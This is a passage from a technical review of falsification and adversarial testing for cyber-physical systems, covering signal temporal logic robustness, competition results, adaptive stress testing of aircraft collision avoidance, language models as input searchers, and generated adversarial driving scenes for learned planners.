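A search needs a measure of how close each simulation comes to a violation, which a verdict of "true" or "false" doesn't provide. Signal temporal logic (STL) can provide one. Its basic statements have the form h(x(t)) ≥ 0, where x(t) contains the values of all signals at time t. Its temporal operators have time bounds. For example, G[0,20] (speed ≤ 120) means that the speed never exceeds 120 in the first 20 seconds.

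The robustness ρ(φ, x, t) measures by how much the signals x satisfy or violate the formula φ from time t onwards. These rules define it:

- For h(x(t)) ≥ 0, it is h(x(t)).
- For ¬φ, it is −ρ(φ, x, t).
- For φ ∧ ψ, it is the smaller of the two robustness values, and for φ ∨ ψ the larger.
- For G[a,b] φ, it is the smallest value of ρ(φ, x, t′) for any t′ from t + a to t + b.
- For F[a,b] φ, it is the largest such value.
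- For φ U[a,b] ψ, the tester takes, for each such t′, the smaller of ρ(ψ, x, t′) and the lowest value of ρ(φ, x, t″) for t″ from t to t′. The robustness is the largest of the results.

A positive value means that the run satisfies the formula, and a negative value means that it violates it. If M(x₀, u) is the run that the simulator produces from initial state x₀ and input u, falsification becomes a minimisation problem:

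minimise ρ(φ, M(x₀, u), 0) over x₀ and u

The search can stop as soon as it reaches a negative value.

Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, illustrate this with a standard benchmark, a simulated car with an automatic transmission. The car starts at rest, and the tester controls the throttle (0 to 100) and the brake (0 to 325) for 50 seconds. The requirement, known as AT1, is the speed limit above. Its basic statement is 120 − speed(t) ≥ 0, so its robustness is 120 minus the highest speed in the first 20 seconds.

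To make the search finite, the tester sets the throttle at seven evenly spaced times and the brake at three, and the simulator interpolates between them. Each input is a list of ten numbers. With full throttle at the first three points, none afterwards and no braking, the car reaches 119.6 by 20 seconds, which gives a robustness of about +0.4. It exceeds 120 shortly afterwards, when the requirement no longer applies. With full throttle at all seven points, the car reaches 120.2 within the 20 seconds, and the robustness is about −0.2. A car that never moves also passes, but it is much further from a violation, with a robustness of 120.

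Robustness can be a poor guide when a formula combines signals on different scales. Requirement AT6a concerns the same car:

(G[0,30] rpm ≤ 3000) → (G[0,4] speed ≤ 35)

The car violates the requirement if it exceeds a speed of 35 within four seconds while its engine stays at or below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds. The robustness is the larger of two numbers: the peak engine speed minus 3,000, and 35 minus the car's peak speed in the first four seconds. If the engine peaks at 3,500, the robustness is 500 whether the car reaches a speed of 10 or 34. Robustness therefore gives the search no information about the car's speed until the peak engine speed is close to 3,000. Rescaling the signals can help, but, as Corso and colleagues note, the tester may not know the signals' ranges in advance.

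### Sampling and optimisation

The simplest method draws inputs at random and ignores the robustness of earlier runs. It serves as a baseline in ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for tools that test and verify systems with continuous dynamics. In the falsification category, each tool makes ten attempts to violate each requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. In the latest results, published in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), random sampling never violated AT1, but it violated a limit on the same car's engine speed after 7.6 simulations on average.

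Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the runs so far. For each untried input, the model predicts the robustness and how uncertain that prediction is. The next simulation tests an input where the predicted robustness is low or the uncertainty is high. On AT1, one Bayesian method, ConBO-LS, found no violation in ten attempts. Another, Part-X, divides the input space into smaller regions and models each one separately. It found a violation in all ten attempts, after 34.9 simulations on average. ConBO-LS was at a disadvantage because it had to share its 1,500 simulations among all ten requirements for the car. Part-X also estimated, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.07% of the input space violates AT1, which helps to explain why random sampling failed.

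Evolutionary methods work with a population of inputs. The widely used CMA-ES draws inputs from a normal distribution, keeps those with the lowest robustness, and moves and reshapes the distribution to produce more like them. The tool ForeSee uses CMA-ES and addresses the problem of scale by choosing which parts of the formula to measure numerically and which to treat as true or false. It found a violation of AT1 in eight of ten attempts, after 472.6 simulations on average.

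When each simulation takes hours, a tool can search a faster imitation of the system, called a surrogate. ARIsTEO, for example, learns a surrogate from a few runs of the simulator, searches it for violations, and checks them on the simulator. If a violation does not occur there, ARIsTEO uses the result to improve the surrogate.

### Searching step by step

These methods usually choose a whole input signal before the run begins, but a tester can also build a run one step at a time. A rapidly-exploring random tree starts from the initial state and grows by repeatedly picking a random point in the state space, finding the nearest state already in the tree, and simulating a step from there towards the point. Lee and colleagues point out that it is unclear what "nearest" means when a state mixes altitudes, speeds and software variables, and that the method has to read and restore states that many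 simulators do not expose.

Their own method, adaptive stress testing, searches for the most likely failure and not just for any failure. They argue that a tester can nearly always cause a failure somehow, for instance by having an oncoming car swerve at the last moment. The tester therefore needs a model of how likely each disturbance is, such as a gust of wind or a pilot's turn. If p(xₜ | sₜ) is the probability density of disturbance xₜ in state sₜ, the aim is to

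maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … over runs that end in failure.

The search uses a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns from rewards by trial and error. At each step, the algorithm receives a reward of log p(xₜ | sₜ). At the end of the run, it receives a fixed bonus if the run failed, or otherwise a penalty equal to the miss distance, which is how far the run was from failing. Adding the log densities is equivalent to multiplying the densities, so the most likely failing run gets the highest total reward of all failing runs. The bonus must be large enough that any failing run gets a higher total reward than a run that doesn't fail.

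The algorithm in the aircraft study was Monte Carlo tree search, which Sankur and colleagues also used. At each point in the tree, it chooses the continuation with the highest value of

Q + c √(log N / n)

where Q is the average reward from that continuation so far, N is the number of visits to that point, n is the number of times the search has tried the continuation, and c sets how much the search explores. The second term gives rarely tried continuations a chance.

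Lee and colleagues designed a search that doesn't need to read the simulator's hidden state. At each step, the search chooses a seed, a number that determines what the simulator's random number generator produces. The same seeds always reproduce the same run, so the search can return to any earlier point by restarting the simulator and replaying the seeds that led there.

### The aircraft collision-avoidance study

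The system under test was ACAS X, which warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. It was then under development and has since become the standard chosen to replace TCAS. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Simulated pilots followed the first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. The search controlled the manoeuvres that ACAS X did not dictate.

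The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Given the same computing time, random simulation found none in the two-aircraft encounters. Where the search found no near collision, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one.

Many of the two-aircraft failures depended on timing. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude after ACAS X issued its instructions but before the pilots responded, so one began to climb from below the other. Other failures required pilots to manoeuvre very aggressively, which Lee and colleagues considered extremely unlikely.

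The search found a failure involving three aircraft that exposed a weakness in ACAS X's logic. The system decides which aircraft should climb and which should descend by exchanging messages between pairs. In rare cases all three aircraft received conflicting messages, and the system instructed them all to keep the same vertical speed, so they approached each other without separating vertically. The developers already knew about the problem and were working on it, but the search found it without any prior description of it, which is good evidence that the method can uncover real design flaws.

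The researchers then ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded the search for making only one of them fail. From 2,700 encounters, they found 28 runs in which only ACAS X failed. When they reversed the roles, they found 39 in which only TCAS failed. This agrees with other studies that found ACAS X safer, but the counts are not accident rates, because the search targeted failures.

Replaying seeds reproduces a hidden state but does not reveal it to the tester. Sitorus and colleagues therefore train a tester with a memory of its earlier observations and actions. It controls several ships and tries to cause a collision with the ship under test. The tester remained effective when they replaced the collision-avoidance software with another version.

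### Tools and competition results

S-TaLiRo and Breach, two long-established Matlab toolboxes, compute robustness and search for inputs that lower it. Several competitors build on them, and Ψ-TaLiRo is a Python version of S-TaLiRo. VerifAI, a toolkit from the University of California, Berkeley, is for systems with machine-learning components. It can take its scenarios from Scenic, a language for describing a range of scenes, such as a car parked at a slight angle near the kerb. VerifAI then draws examples from that range.

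Eight tools took part in ARCH-COMP in 2026, and Khandait and colleagues declined to name a winner because each had strengths and weaknesses. One newcomer, CRLFal, uses reinforcement learning with feedback during each run on how much the system's current behaviour contributes to a violation. It found a violation in every attempt on the ten automatic transmission requirements, with averages of 13 to 53 simulations. FReaK did not take part in 2026, but it had the best result of the 2025 competition tools on 20 of the 21 requirements that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used for their comparison.

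The shape of the input signal can matter as much as the search method. Under requirement AT51, a car that shifts into first gear must stay there for 2.5 seconds. When tools could choose their own signal shapes, random sampling found a violation in one attempt out of ten. It found one in every attempt, after 20.5 simulations on average, when throttle and brake had to stay constant between jumps.

### Language models as falsifiers

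LLM-Falsifier (Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, September 2026) uses a large language model to choose inputs. The prompt contains the STL formula, the names and ranges of the signals, and the ten most recent inputs with their robustness. It also includes the output signals at several times and the "critical time" that determined the robustness, such as the moment of highest speed for AT1. The model proposes one input, the simulator runs it, and the result goes into the next prompt.

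The researchers compared LLM-Falsifier with the 2025 competition results on 21 requirements. They ranked the tools by how many of their ten attempts succeeded, then by the average number of simulations in successful attempts. With OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 requirements, tying with FReaK on two of them. On six, it found a violation in the first simulation of every attempt. The next table shows a selection of the results, with the number of successful attempts followed by the average number of simulations.

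| Requirement | Random sampling | Best 2025 tool | LLM-Falsifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: speed limit for 20 seconds | 0 | 10 (4.8) | 10 (1.0) |
| AT51: no quick shift out of first gear | 1 (923.0) | 10 (8.7) | 0 |
| AT6a: low speed while the engine runs slowly | 10 (74.4) | 10 (7.4) | 10 (3.3) |
| CC5: timing of gaps in a line of five cars | 10 (28.5) | 10 (31.4) | 10 (17.1) |
| CCx: minimum gap between neighbouring cars | 7 (338.1) | 10 (110.5) | 10 (9.0) |
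| NN: magnet settles at its target position | 10 (38.6) | 10 (2.0) | 1 (97.0) |
| SC: condenser pressure stays within limits | 0 | 10 (45.1) | 0 |

LLM-Falsifier was limited to 100 simulations per attempt to control costs, while the other tools had 1,500, so more simulations might have turned some of its failures into successes. The limit doesn't explain its poor result on the magnet controller, which random sampling falsified after 38.6 simulations on average. In the 2026 competition, CRLFal needed only 4.5 simulations on average for CC5, which changes one ranking.

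To find out which information in the prompt helped, the researchers removed parts of it and repeated the experiments with a smaller model, gpt-5-nano. Given only numbered inputs and robustness values, the model found a violation of AT1 in nine of ten attempts, after 25.2 simulations on average. With the formula and signal names added, every attempt succeeded and the average fell to 1.4 simulations. For AT6a, the output signals and critical time also helped, and the full prompt cut the average from 42.6 simulations to 9.7. But for CC5, the model succeeded in all ten attempts with the bare prompt and in only seven with the full prompt.

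Larger models did better on the hardest requirements but took longer. On CCx, gpt-5-mini succeeded in all ten attempts, gpt-5-nano in one, and the open-weight gpt-oss-20b in none. Each round on the transmission benchmark took 81.8 seconds with gpt-5-mini and 4.4 seconds with gpt-oss-20b, so the method makes most sense when simulations are slow or expensive.

The models may have encountered these benchmarks in training. The transmission benchmark has been public since 2015, and many papers discuss it. The 2026 competition report even describes how to violate AT1, because the developers of another tool, ATheNA, gave their tool a hand-written hint to keep the throttle high and the brake low. That report appeared too late to be in the GPT-5 models' training data, but they could have learned similar advice from earlier publications. The prompt experiments do not show whether the models had seen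 the benchmark, since the names "throttle" and "brake" help a model both to reason about a car and to recognise the benchmark.

Memory isn't needed to explain the result on AT1, though. gpt-oss-20b's written reasoning was only that exceeding the limit requires high throttle and low brake. ATheNA had the same hint and still failed in all ten attempts, because even full throttle exceeds the limit by only 0.2, so a numerical search has to get very close to the extreme values. A language model can write "100" and "0" straight away. An engineer who held each signal at its minimum or maximum throughout would find the violation within four simulations, but Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues did not include this baseline.

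A preference for extreme or round numbers may also explain a result on the magnet controller. With the bare prompt, gpt-5-nano violated a second requirement, NNx, in the first simulation of every attempt, while random sampling never did. The prompt gave neither signal names nor a formula, so the model could not have used the signals' meaning to find the violation.

The failures on AT51 and on a similar requirement for fourth gear are evidence against simple recall, because other tools had solved both in public competitions. Renaming the signals or using unpublished simulators would be a better check. The competition's five synthetic models would be a start, since their outputs have uninformative names such as "b", but the LLM-Falsifier study did not use them.

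GLLMPro, another tool based on a language model, used GPT-5 and the original signal names in the 2026 competition. It also violated AT1 in the first simulation of every attempt. On AT51 it succeeded every time with inputs that jump between constant values, but it needed 36.4 simulations on average, more than random sampling. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues say the gear requirements are difficult because gears are whole numbers, so the robustness stays at fixed levels such as 0.5 and doesn't guide the search.

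### No warning from the interruption counter

The crossing is a simpler example of the same problem. A pedestrian who tosses a fair coin exposes the faulty controller in only 1 run in 64, or (1/2)⁶, because six tosses must each have a particular result. A tester needs 191 such runs for a 95% chance of seeing the collision, and a simulator can easily do that many.

If the counter acted after 20 interruptions, the probability of finding the fault in one run would be (1/2)²¹, or about 1 in 2.1 million. The tester would need about 6.3 million runs for the same 95% chance of finding it, which would take 73 days at one second per run. With ARCH-COMP's limit of 1,500 simulations, the chance would be about 0.07%. Random inputs in the satellite study missed three faults of this kind.

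Robustness does not improve these odds. Let v be the vehicle's distance from the crossing in cells, and let p be 1 when the pedestrian is on the kerb and 0 when on the crossing. The safety requirement becomes G ((v ≥ 0.5) ∨ (p ≥ 0.5)), and its robustness is the minimum of max(v − 0.5, p − 0.5) over the run. A collision gives −0.5. Every safe run in which the vehicle reaches cell 1 gives +0.5, whether the counter is at 0 or 19. Measuring distance in metres would not help, because the vehicle waits in the same place each time.

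An optimiser given only the robustness value cannot distinguish a run with 19 interruptions from a run with none. Bayesian optimisation would model robustness as the same everywhere, and CMA-ES would have no better inputs to move towards. Methods for estimating the probability of rare failures can have the same problem. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review conducted with industry practitioners, describes subset simulation, which reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events with increasing risk scores. At the crossing, a risk score based on distance provides no such intermediate events. The practitioners already used similar techniques and were concerned instead that realistic traffic scenarios have too many dimensions.

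Adaptive stress testing can even favour runs that are further from triggering the fault. Each coin toss contributes log ½, or about −0.69, to the reward. Suppose a run ends when the vehicle reaches cell 4 or collides. With the original counter, if the pedestrian stays on the kerb, the vehicle arrives in five steps, which contribute about −3.5. If the pedestrian causes four interruptions and then lets the vehicle go, the run takes at least 13 steps, which contribute about −9.0. Both runs have the same miss distance, so the second gets a lower reward even though it almost triggered the fault. The search's exploration term may still lead it to the collision, but the reward doesn't help until it gets there.

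If testers suspect there is a counter, they can reward interruptions directly. Similarly, Bloem and colleagues' tester can look for a counter that an engineer has written into the fault model. In *Automated Test Synthesis via Network Flows*, Badithela argues more generally that falsification works well for low-level continuous motion, and that a hierarchical approach could help when continuous motion and discrete decisions interact.

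The search would be much easier if the tester could read the counter's value. The tester could then save the simulation after each new interruption and return to that point whenever the vehicle drove on. Each interruption, and the final step onto the crossing, would take two attempts on average. The tester would need about 12 attempts for the original counter and 42 for the counter with a threshold of 20, compared with about two million random runs for the latter.

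## Test agents that move continuously

A grid can record whether a pedestrian is on the crossing, but whether a real car can stop in time depends on its speed and its distance from the pedestrian. A car travelling at 10 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop. If it brakes hard straight away, it can stop for a pedestrian who steps out 12 metres ahead, but no controller could stop it in time for one who steps out 8 metres ahead. A coarse grid may put both cases in the same cell.

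Falsification handles continuous motion, but most falsification tools return a fixed list of inputs for one version of the software. A test agent that responds to the system needs a rule for choosing its next move. Engineers can calculate that move from a model of the system's motion, or train the agent in a simulator. They can also start from realistic traffic and change one vehicle's path until the scene meets a specification.

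### Calculating the hardest move

Akella, Ahmadi and colleagues (2023), in *Barrier-Based Test Synthesis for Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Timed Reach-Avoid Specifications*, look for tests that are hard for a machine whatever controller drives it. They describe its motion by

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

where x is the state, such as position and speed, and u is the control input, such as steering and acceleration. The tester knows f and g but not how the controller chooses u. The system has to reach a goal by a deadline and stay clear of every obstacle:

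F[0,t_max] (at goal) ∧ G (clear of obstacle 1) ∧ G (clear of obstacle 2) ∧ …

The method measures safety with a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe region and zero on its boundary. In every safe state, at least one available input must satisfy

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. So h may fall quickly while it is large, must fall more slowly as it approaches zero, and may not fall at all once it gets there. A system that starts in the safe region and always obeys the inequality never leaves it.

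For the car, let s be the distance to an occupied crossing and v the speed. A suitable function is h = s − v²/10, the distance left over if the car brakes to a stop at 5 m/s². If u is the acceleration, then ḣ = −v − vu/5. With α(h) = h and a speed of 10 m/s, the inequality has these consequences:

| Distance to the crossing | h | What the inequality requires |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 10 | do not accelerate |
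| 12 m | 2 | brake at 4 m/s² or harder |
| 10 m | 0 | brake at the full 5 m/s² |
| 8 m | −2 | brake at 6 m/s², which the car cannot do |

Let d stand for everything the tester controls, such as the positions of the obstacles, and let U(x, d) be the set of inputs that obey the inequality for every obstacle. A second barrier function, h_F, is positive at the goal. Akella and colleagues define the difficulty measure of a test as

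M(x, d) = max ḣ_F(x, d, u) over all u in U(x, d)

which is the fastest progress towards the goal that a safe controller could make. The tester chooses the d that makes M as small as possible. If U(x, d) is empty, so that no safe input exists, M takes a value at least as low as any possible rate of progress. The tester repeats the calculation as x changes, so the obstacles move in response to the system.

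Akella and colleagues prove that a hardest test exists in every state. They assume that the states and tests form closed and bounded sets, that linear inequalities limit the inputs, and that the barrier functions are smooth enough. The proof also covers tests that alter the machine itself, for example by simulating a motor failure or extra friction. In a version with discrete time steps and finitely many inputs and tests, the tester can plan several steps ahead.

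A hardest test can be useless. In the example tests for a simulated wheeled robot, the tester put the obstacle on top of the robot, which left the robot with no safe input. On a 10 × 10 grid, the tester put the obstacle on top of the goal. The researchers therefore allow the permitted tests to depend on the state and the time, and prove that their results still hold, but the engineer has to write the rule that excludes useless tests.

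The researchers tried this version on a quadruped that had to reach a goal while two other robots got in its way. The other robots could stand only at the corners of the one-metre square the quadruped was in. The quadruped tended to cut corners between squares, and one of the robots would move to block it. About 20 seconds into the first run, the quadruped reacted slowly and briefly came closer to a robot than the 0.3-metre minimum. A second run produced similar behaviour. The experiment shows that the approach can work on hardware, but not how good it is at finding faults, because the researchers did not compare the test with any other method.

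Akella and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the hardest test at each moment does not necessarily make the whole run hard. At the crossing, their tester would keep the pedestrian on the road permanently, because that stops every safe vehicle. It would therefore never trigger the interruption counter. Triggering it requires the pedestrian to step back five times, and each step back makes the test easier at that moment.

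### Training an adversary on a temporal formula

If the system's motion is too complex to write down, a test agent can learn by trial and error. In *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019) train test agents by reinforcement learning. Each agent learns a policy, which assigns an action to each state, so that an engineer can reuse the agent after changing the system.

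The engineer writes one temporal formula ψ for the system and a ranked list of constraints for the agent, such as speed limits. The agent receives its reward at the end of each run:

- If it has met all its constraints, the reward is the robustness of ¬ψ, which is positive if the system violated its specification.
- If it has broken any, it receives a penalty proportional to M, the number of constraints ranked at or below the most important one it broke.

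With three constraints, the agent is penalised three units for breaking the most important and one unit for breaking the least important. It therefore cannot gain by breaking an important rule to keep a minor one. Adaptive stress testing also trains adversaries, but Qin and colleagues point out that its users must design the rewards by hand.

Their first experiment is a chase on a 4 × 4 grid, where the agent must catch an evader that moves two cells at a time. After training, the agent succeeded from 163 of 240 starting positions (68%), while ten agents with random policies averaged about 10%. The researchers then changed the grid or the evader without retraining the agent. The last column gives the results of a single random agent for comparison.

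| Setting | Trained agent | Random agent |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 67.9% | 2.9% |
| 2 × 2 grid | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 5 × 5 grid | 70.3% | 1.0% |
| 10 × 10 grid | 9.3% | 0.3% |
| Evader moves one cell at a time | 67.9% | 7.1% |
| Evader moves four cells at a time | 72.5% | 2.9% |

The agent performs well against a faster or slower evader but not on a much larger grid. It still beats the random agent on the larger grid, but an engineer who relied on it would miss most of the starting positions from which it could have succeeded on the smaller grid.

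Two theorems state when a violation carries over. The first concerns new starting states. Suppose that training has converged and that the agent has caused a violation with a margin of τ. If the agent's expected reward from a new starting state differs from the old one by less than a sufficiently small δ, it will obey its constraints there too, and the margin of the violation will be at least

τ − δ/γᵀ

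where T is the number of steps and γ, a number just below 1, discounts later rewards. The guarantee weakens quickly as runs get longer. With γ = 0.99 and 300 steps, γᵀ is about 0.05, so a difference of δ can reduce the margin by about 20δ.

The second theorem is that a new system also violates the specification if the old and new systems can always match each other's steps so that their states stay within ε of each other, and ε is smaller than τ. This covers small changes in how a car moves, but not an update that makes the car choose a different manoeuvre, because the two runs soon diverge.

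Qin and colleagues also tested three driving programs in CARLA, a driving simulator. In the first test, the agent drove the car in front and tried to make an adaptive cruise control run into it. The agent had to stay between a minimum and a maximum speed, and it caused a violation in about 55% of runs. In the second test, the agent merged into the other car's lane and caused a collision in 71% of runs after two and a half hours of training, and in 76% after nine and a half hours. The agent had to be in front when it merged, because otherwise it could always cause a crash by driving into the other car's side.

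The third program had to avoid running a red light. The agent, driving ahead, learned to cross legally on yellow while leading the car behind it into the intersection as the light turned red. It succeeded in 64% of runs. No constraint specified this tactic, and the agent broke none of its own rules, so this result is the study's best evidence that temporal formulas can produce a useful adversary. However, all three driving programs were simple hand-written controllers. The driving experiments tested transfer only to new starting positions, and the evidence that an agent works on a changed system comes from the grid experiments. Some failing starting positions had no failing neighbours, perhaps because training had not converged.

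The current state also doesn't give a policy enough information at the crossing. The pedestrian has to step back after the first four interruptions but stay after the fifth. The positions are the same each time, so a deterministic policy needs memory to distinguish these cases.

### Games between learning agents

*STLGame* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses networks with such a memory. To design a controller that copes with hostile agents, it trains both sides in a zero-sum game, where one side maximises the robustness of an STL formula and the other minimises it. *Enforcing Signal Temporal Logic Specifications in Multi-Agent Adversarial Environments* earlier studied such games with finitely many states, while *STLGame* allows continuous states and actions.

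The aim is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own policy. The researchers approach it by fictitious play. In each round, both sides learn a best response β to the average of everything the opponent has learned so far, then add it to their own average:

πₖ₊₁ = (k/(k+1)) πₖ + (1/(k+1)) βₖ₊₁

To find each best response, they calculate how small changes to the network would affect the robustness of the whole run, and adjust the network accordingly. This brought both sides close to an equilibrium in games between two cars and between two drones. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm given the same number of simulation steps didn't converge, because its only reward came at the end of each run. Qin and colleagues' agents also receive their reward only at the end, so the same problem could arise in longer or more complex tests.

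The drone experiment shows a risk of reusing a fixed set of test agents. The researchers collected strong opponents and trained a second controller against only some of them. The table gives the share of runs in which each controller satisfied its specification.

| Controller | Drones: familiar opponents | Drones: new opponents | Cars: familiar opponents | Cars: new opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
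| Equilibrium | 94.7% | 88.0% | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| Trained on the familiar opponents only | 96.0% | 0.0% | 20.0% | 2.0% |

The second drone controller does slightly better against the familiar opponents but fails against every new one. If developers train and test a system against the same agents, a high pass rate may mean only that it has learned to beat those agents. The low scores for both car controllers are harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues note that satisfaction rates depend heavily on where the agents start, and an opponent that starts at the goal may be unbeatable.

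Real road users rarely want to cause a crash. *A Stackelberg Game Approach for Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis* (2025) gives the other agent its own STL formula and looks for a plan that works against all of that agent's best responses. A pedestrian's formula could then describe only crossing the road. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) keeps the adversary hostile but requires it to stay close to a reference model of behaviour.

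### Editing generated traffic

Diffusion models are another source of realistic behaviour. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove random noise that has been added to recorded vehicle paths. It can then turn pure noise into new paths. To generate a dangerous scene, a tester can steer this process towards high robustness for a formula that describes the danger.

STL formulas become unwieldy when a scene contains many vehicles. With ten vehicles, a rule about every pair has to cover 45 combinations. *Guiding Neuro-Symbolic Scenario Generation with Spatio-Temporal Logic* (Bonin, Giacomarra and colleagues, 2026) uses a logic that treats the scene as a changing graph and adds operators such as "somewhere within this distance" and "everywhere within this distance". The method leaves the diffusion model unchanged and searches for initial noise that the model turns into a scene satisfying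 the formula.

*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang et al., 2026) identifies a problem with optimising all the vehicles together. Suppose one vehicle, the attacker, is meant to cut in dangerously and the vehicle under test is meant to respond safely. An optimiser can make the response safer by moving the attacker away, which cancels the attack. The attacker may also chase the vehicle under test as it responds, turning a planned near miss into a collision.

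Their solution is to give every clause of the specification an owner. A clause may refer to several vehicles but can change only its owner's path. Clauses owned by the vehicle under test may refer to the attacker only after the attack has become observable. In the specification for a braking vehicle ahead, for example:

- The attacker follows its original path for 0.8 seconds. It must then start braking harder than 3.5 m/s² before 2 seconds have passed and keep this up for a second, so that the vehicle behind would hit it if it didn't react.
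- The attack becomes observable when the attacker has braked harder than 2 m/s² for 0.4 seconds.
- From 0.6 seconds after the attack becomes observable, the vehicle under test must stay at least 0.5 metres behind the attacker, in its lane and clear of other traffic.

The method starts from a five-second scene in which nothing dangerous happens. It first changes the attacker's path while the vehicle under test keeps its original one. It then fixes the attack and calculates a response, which may differ from the original path only after the reaction delay. At each stage it looks for the smallest edit that satisfies the clauses, by minimising

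(1/T) Σ (‖Δp(t)‖² + Δv(t)²)

where Δp and Δv are the changes in position and speed at each of the T time steps. Finally, a monitor checks the exact specification and rejects any scene that fails it.

The calculated response shows that the attack can be avoided. In the actual test, a planner, the program that chooses a car's path, controls the car instead.

### How many scenes were valid

Zeng and colleagues compared their method with a hand-written objective, a weighted sum of terms for attack, safety and smoothness. They tuned the weights for each scenario type but used one set of parameters for their method throughout. Separate programs checked whether each scene contained the intended threat, was survivable, and kept the attacker on the road and clear of other vehicles. The table gives the share of 100 attempts that passed in each case. CommonRoad and nuScenes are public collections of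 traffic scenes.

| Method | CommonRoad cut-in | CommonRoad braking | nuScenes cut-in | nuScenes braking | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues' method | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Tuned weighted sum | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Their method without clause owners | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Their method with both vehicles solved together | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

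The overall advantage of 0.14 comes mostly from CommonRoad. Giving each clause an owner matters far more than solving for the attacker first, but solving in that order prevents unnecessary collisions. When the researchers solved for both vehicles together, 41% of the cut-ins hit the vehicle under test on its original path, although the specification required only an unsafe gap. When they solved for the attacker first, at most 1% of the cut-ins did.

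Of the 204 scenes that the monitor accepted, 203 also passed the separate checks. An engineer can therefore trust an accepted scene, at least for these two scenario types. The monitor also rejected 81 of the 284 scenes that passed those checks, so it discards some usable tests.

The method works much less well at junctions. For turning scenarios, it produced valid scenes in 13% of attempts on nuScenes and at most 2% on CommonRoad. For crossing pedestrians and cyclists, the rate on nuScenes was 15%.

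### Letting a language model write the specification

An engineer can describe a new scenario in ordinary English and have a large language model draft the formulas. Zeng and colleagues' type checker then looks for unknown terms, clauses that misuse another vehicle's path, reactions that begin before the attack is observable, attacks already in the original scene, and physically impossible speeds or accelerations. It sends any errors back to the model, which can try up to three times to correct them.

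The checker rejected 111 of 698 first drafts. Those drafts produced three valid scenes when run unchanged and 15 after correction.

The evidence that language models do better with temporal logic than with ordinary program code is weaker. Six models wrote both temporal logic specifications and code for an optimisation objective from the same descriptions. The specifications led to 152 valid scenes in 698 attempts, and the code led to 100. However, in the comparison the researchers had chosen in advance, the difference was only 0.04 (95% interval −0.08 to 0.14). The two versions also used different solving procedures, so the language alone may not explain any difference.

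To measure coverage, the researchers used a list of 37 situations that precede crashes, compiled by the US road-safety regulator. The public data could represent 16 of them, and the method produced at least one valid scene for 11, which account for 46.9% of crashes. Four of the 11 had only one valid attempt. Most failures came from specifications that the solver couldn't satisfy in the given scene, such as one that required a turning attacker to stay within the other vehicle's road corridor.

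### What the scenes did to learned planners

The researchers then ran two learned planners, Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner, on 100 valid scenes from each collection and on the unedited versions of those scenes. A run counted as a failure if the planner caused a collision or left the drivable area.

| Collection | Planner | Original scenes | Edited scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Diffusion Planner | 0% | 6% |
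| nuScenes | Flow Planner | 2% | 17% |
| CommonRoad | Diffusion Planner | 3% | 13% |
| CommonRoad | Flow Planner | 4% | 18% |

Almost all the additional failures were collisions with the attacker. On CommonRoad, the vehicle's original path was a successful plan by Diffusion Planner, which helps to explain that planner's low failure rate before editing.

Scenes from a version of the weighted sum caused more failures on nuScenes than scenes from Zeng and colleagues' method (11% for Diffusion Planner and 46% for Flow Planner). The weighted-sum attackers also moved much further from their original paths, a median of 23.7 metres compared with 9.4. Zeng and colleagues' method searches for the smallest edit that meets the specification, so it produces mild attacks unless the specification requires severe ones.

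An added clause made the attacks harsher. It required the attacker to brake to a stop in such a way that the vehicle under test, once it could react, would need to brake at more than 4 m/s² to stop behind the attacker. The next table compares failure rates on the same cases with and without this clause.

| Scenario | Flow Planner: default | Flow Planner: severe | Diffusion Planner: default | Diffusion Planner: severe |
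|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes braking (64 cases) | 13% | 42% | 8% | 11% |
| CommonRoad braking (82 cases) | 14% | 57% | 9% | 28% |
| nuScenes cut-in (62 cases) | 9% | 58% | 2% | 15% |

Changing one number in the specification can thus raise a planner's failure rate several times over. A failure rate is hard to interpret without knowing the severity of the attacks that produced it, and it can't by itself show which generator is better. Greater severity also reduced the share of valid scenes, from 73% to 64% on the nuScenes braking cases.

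Generated scenes can also serve as training data. After the researchers added 1,121 of them to Diffusion Planner's training, it failed on 34.0% of a set of critical scenes, compared with 36.8% after further training on its old data alone. This comparison favours the new data, because the researchers chose the critical scenes partly for how badly the planner trained on old data did on them. The failure rate fell to 26.7% when a clause made the example responses keep a gap of 1.5 seconds, and to 21.7% when the weighted sum's examples kept the same gap. Both planners also drove more slowly in ordinary scenes, so the gain came largely from more cautious driving.

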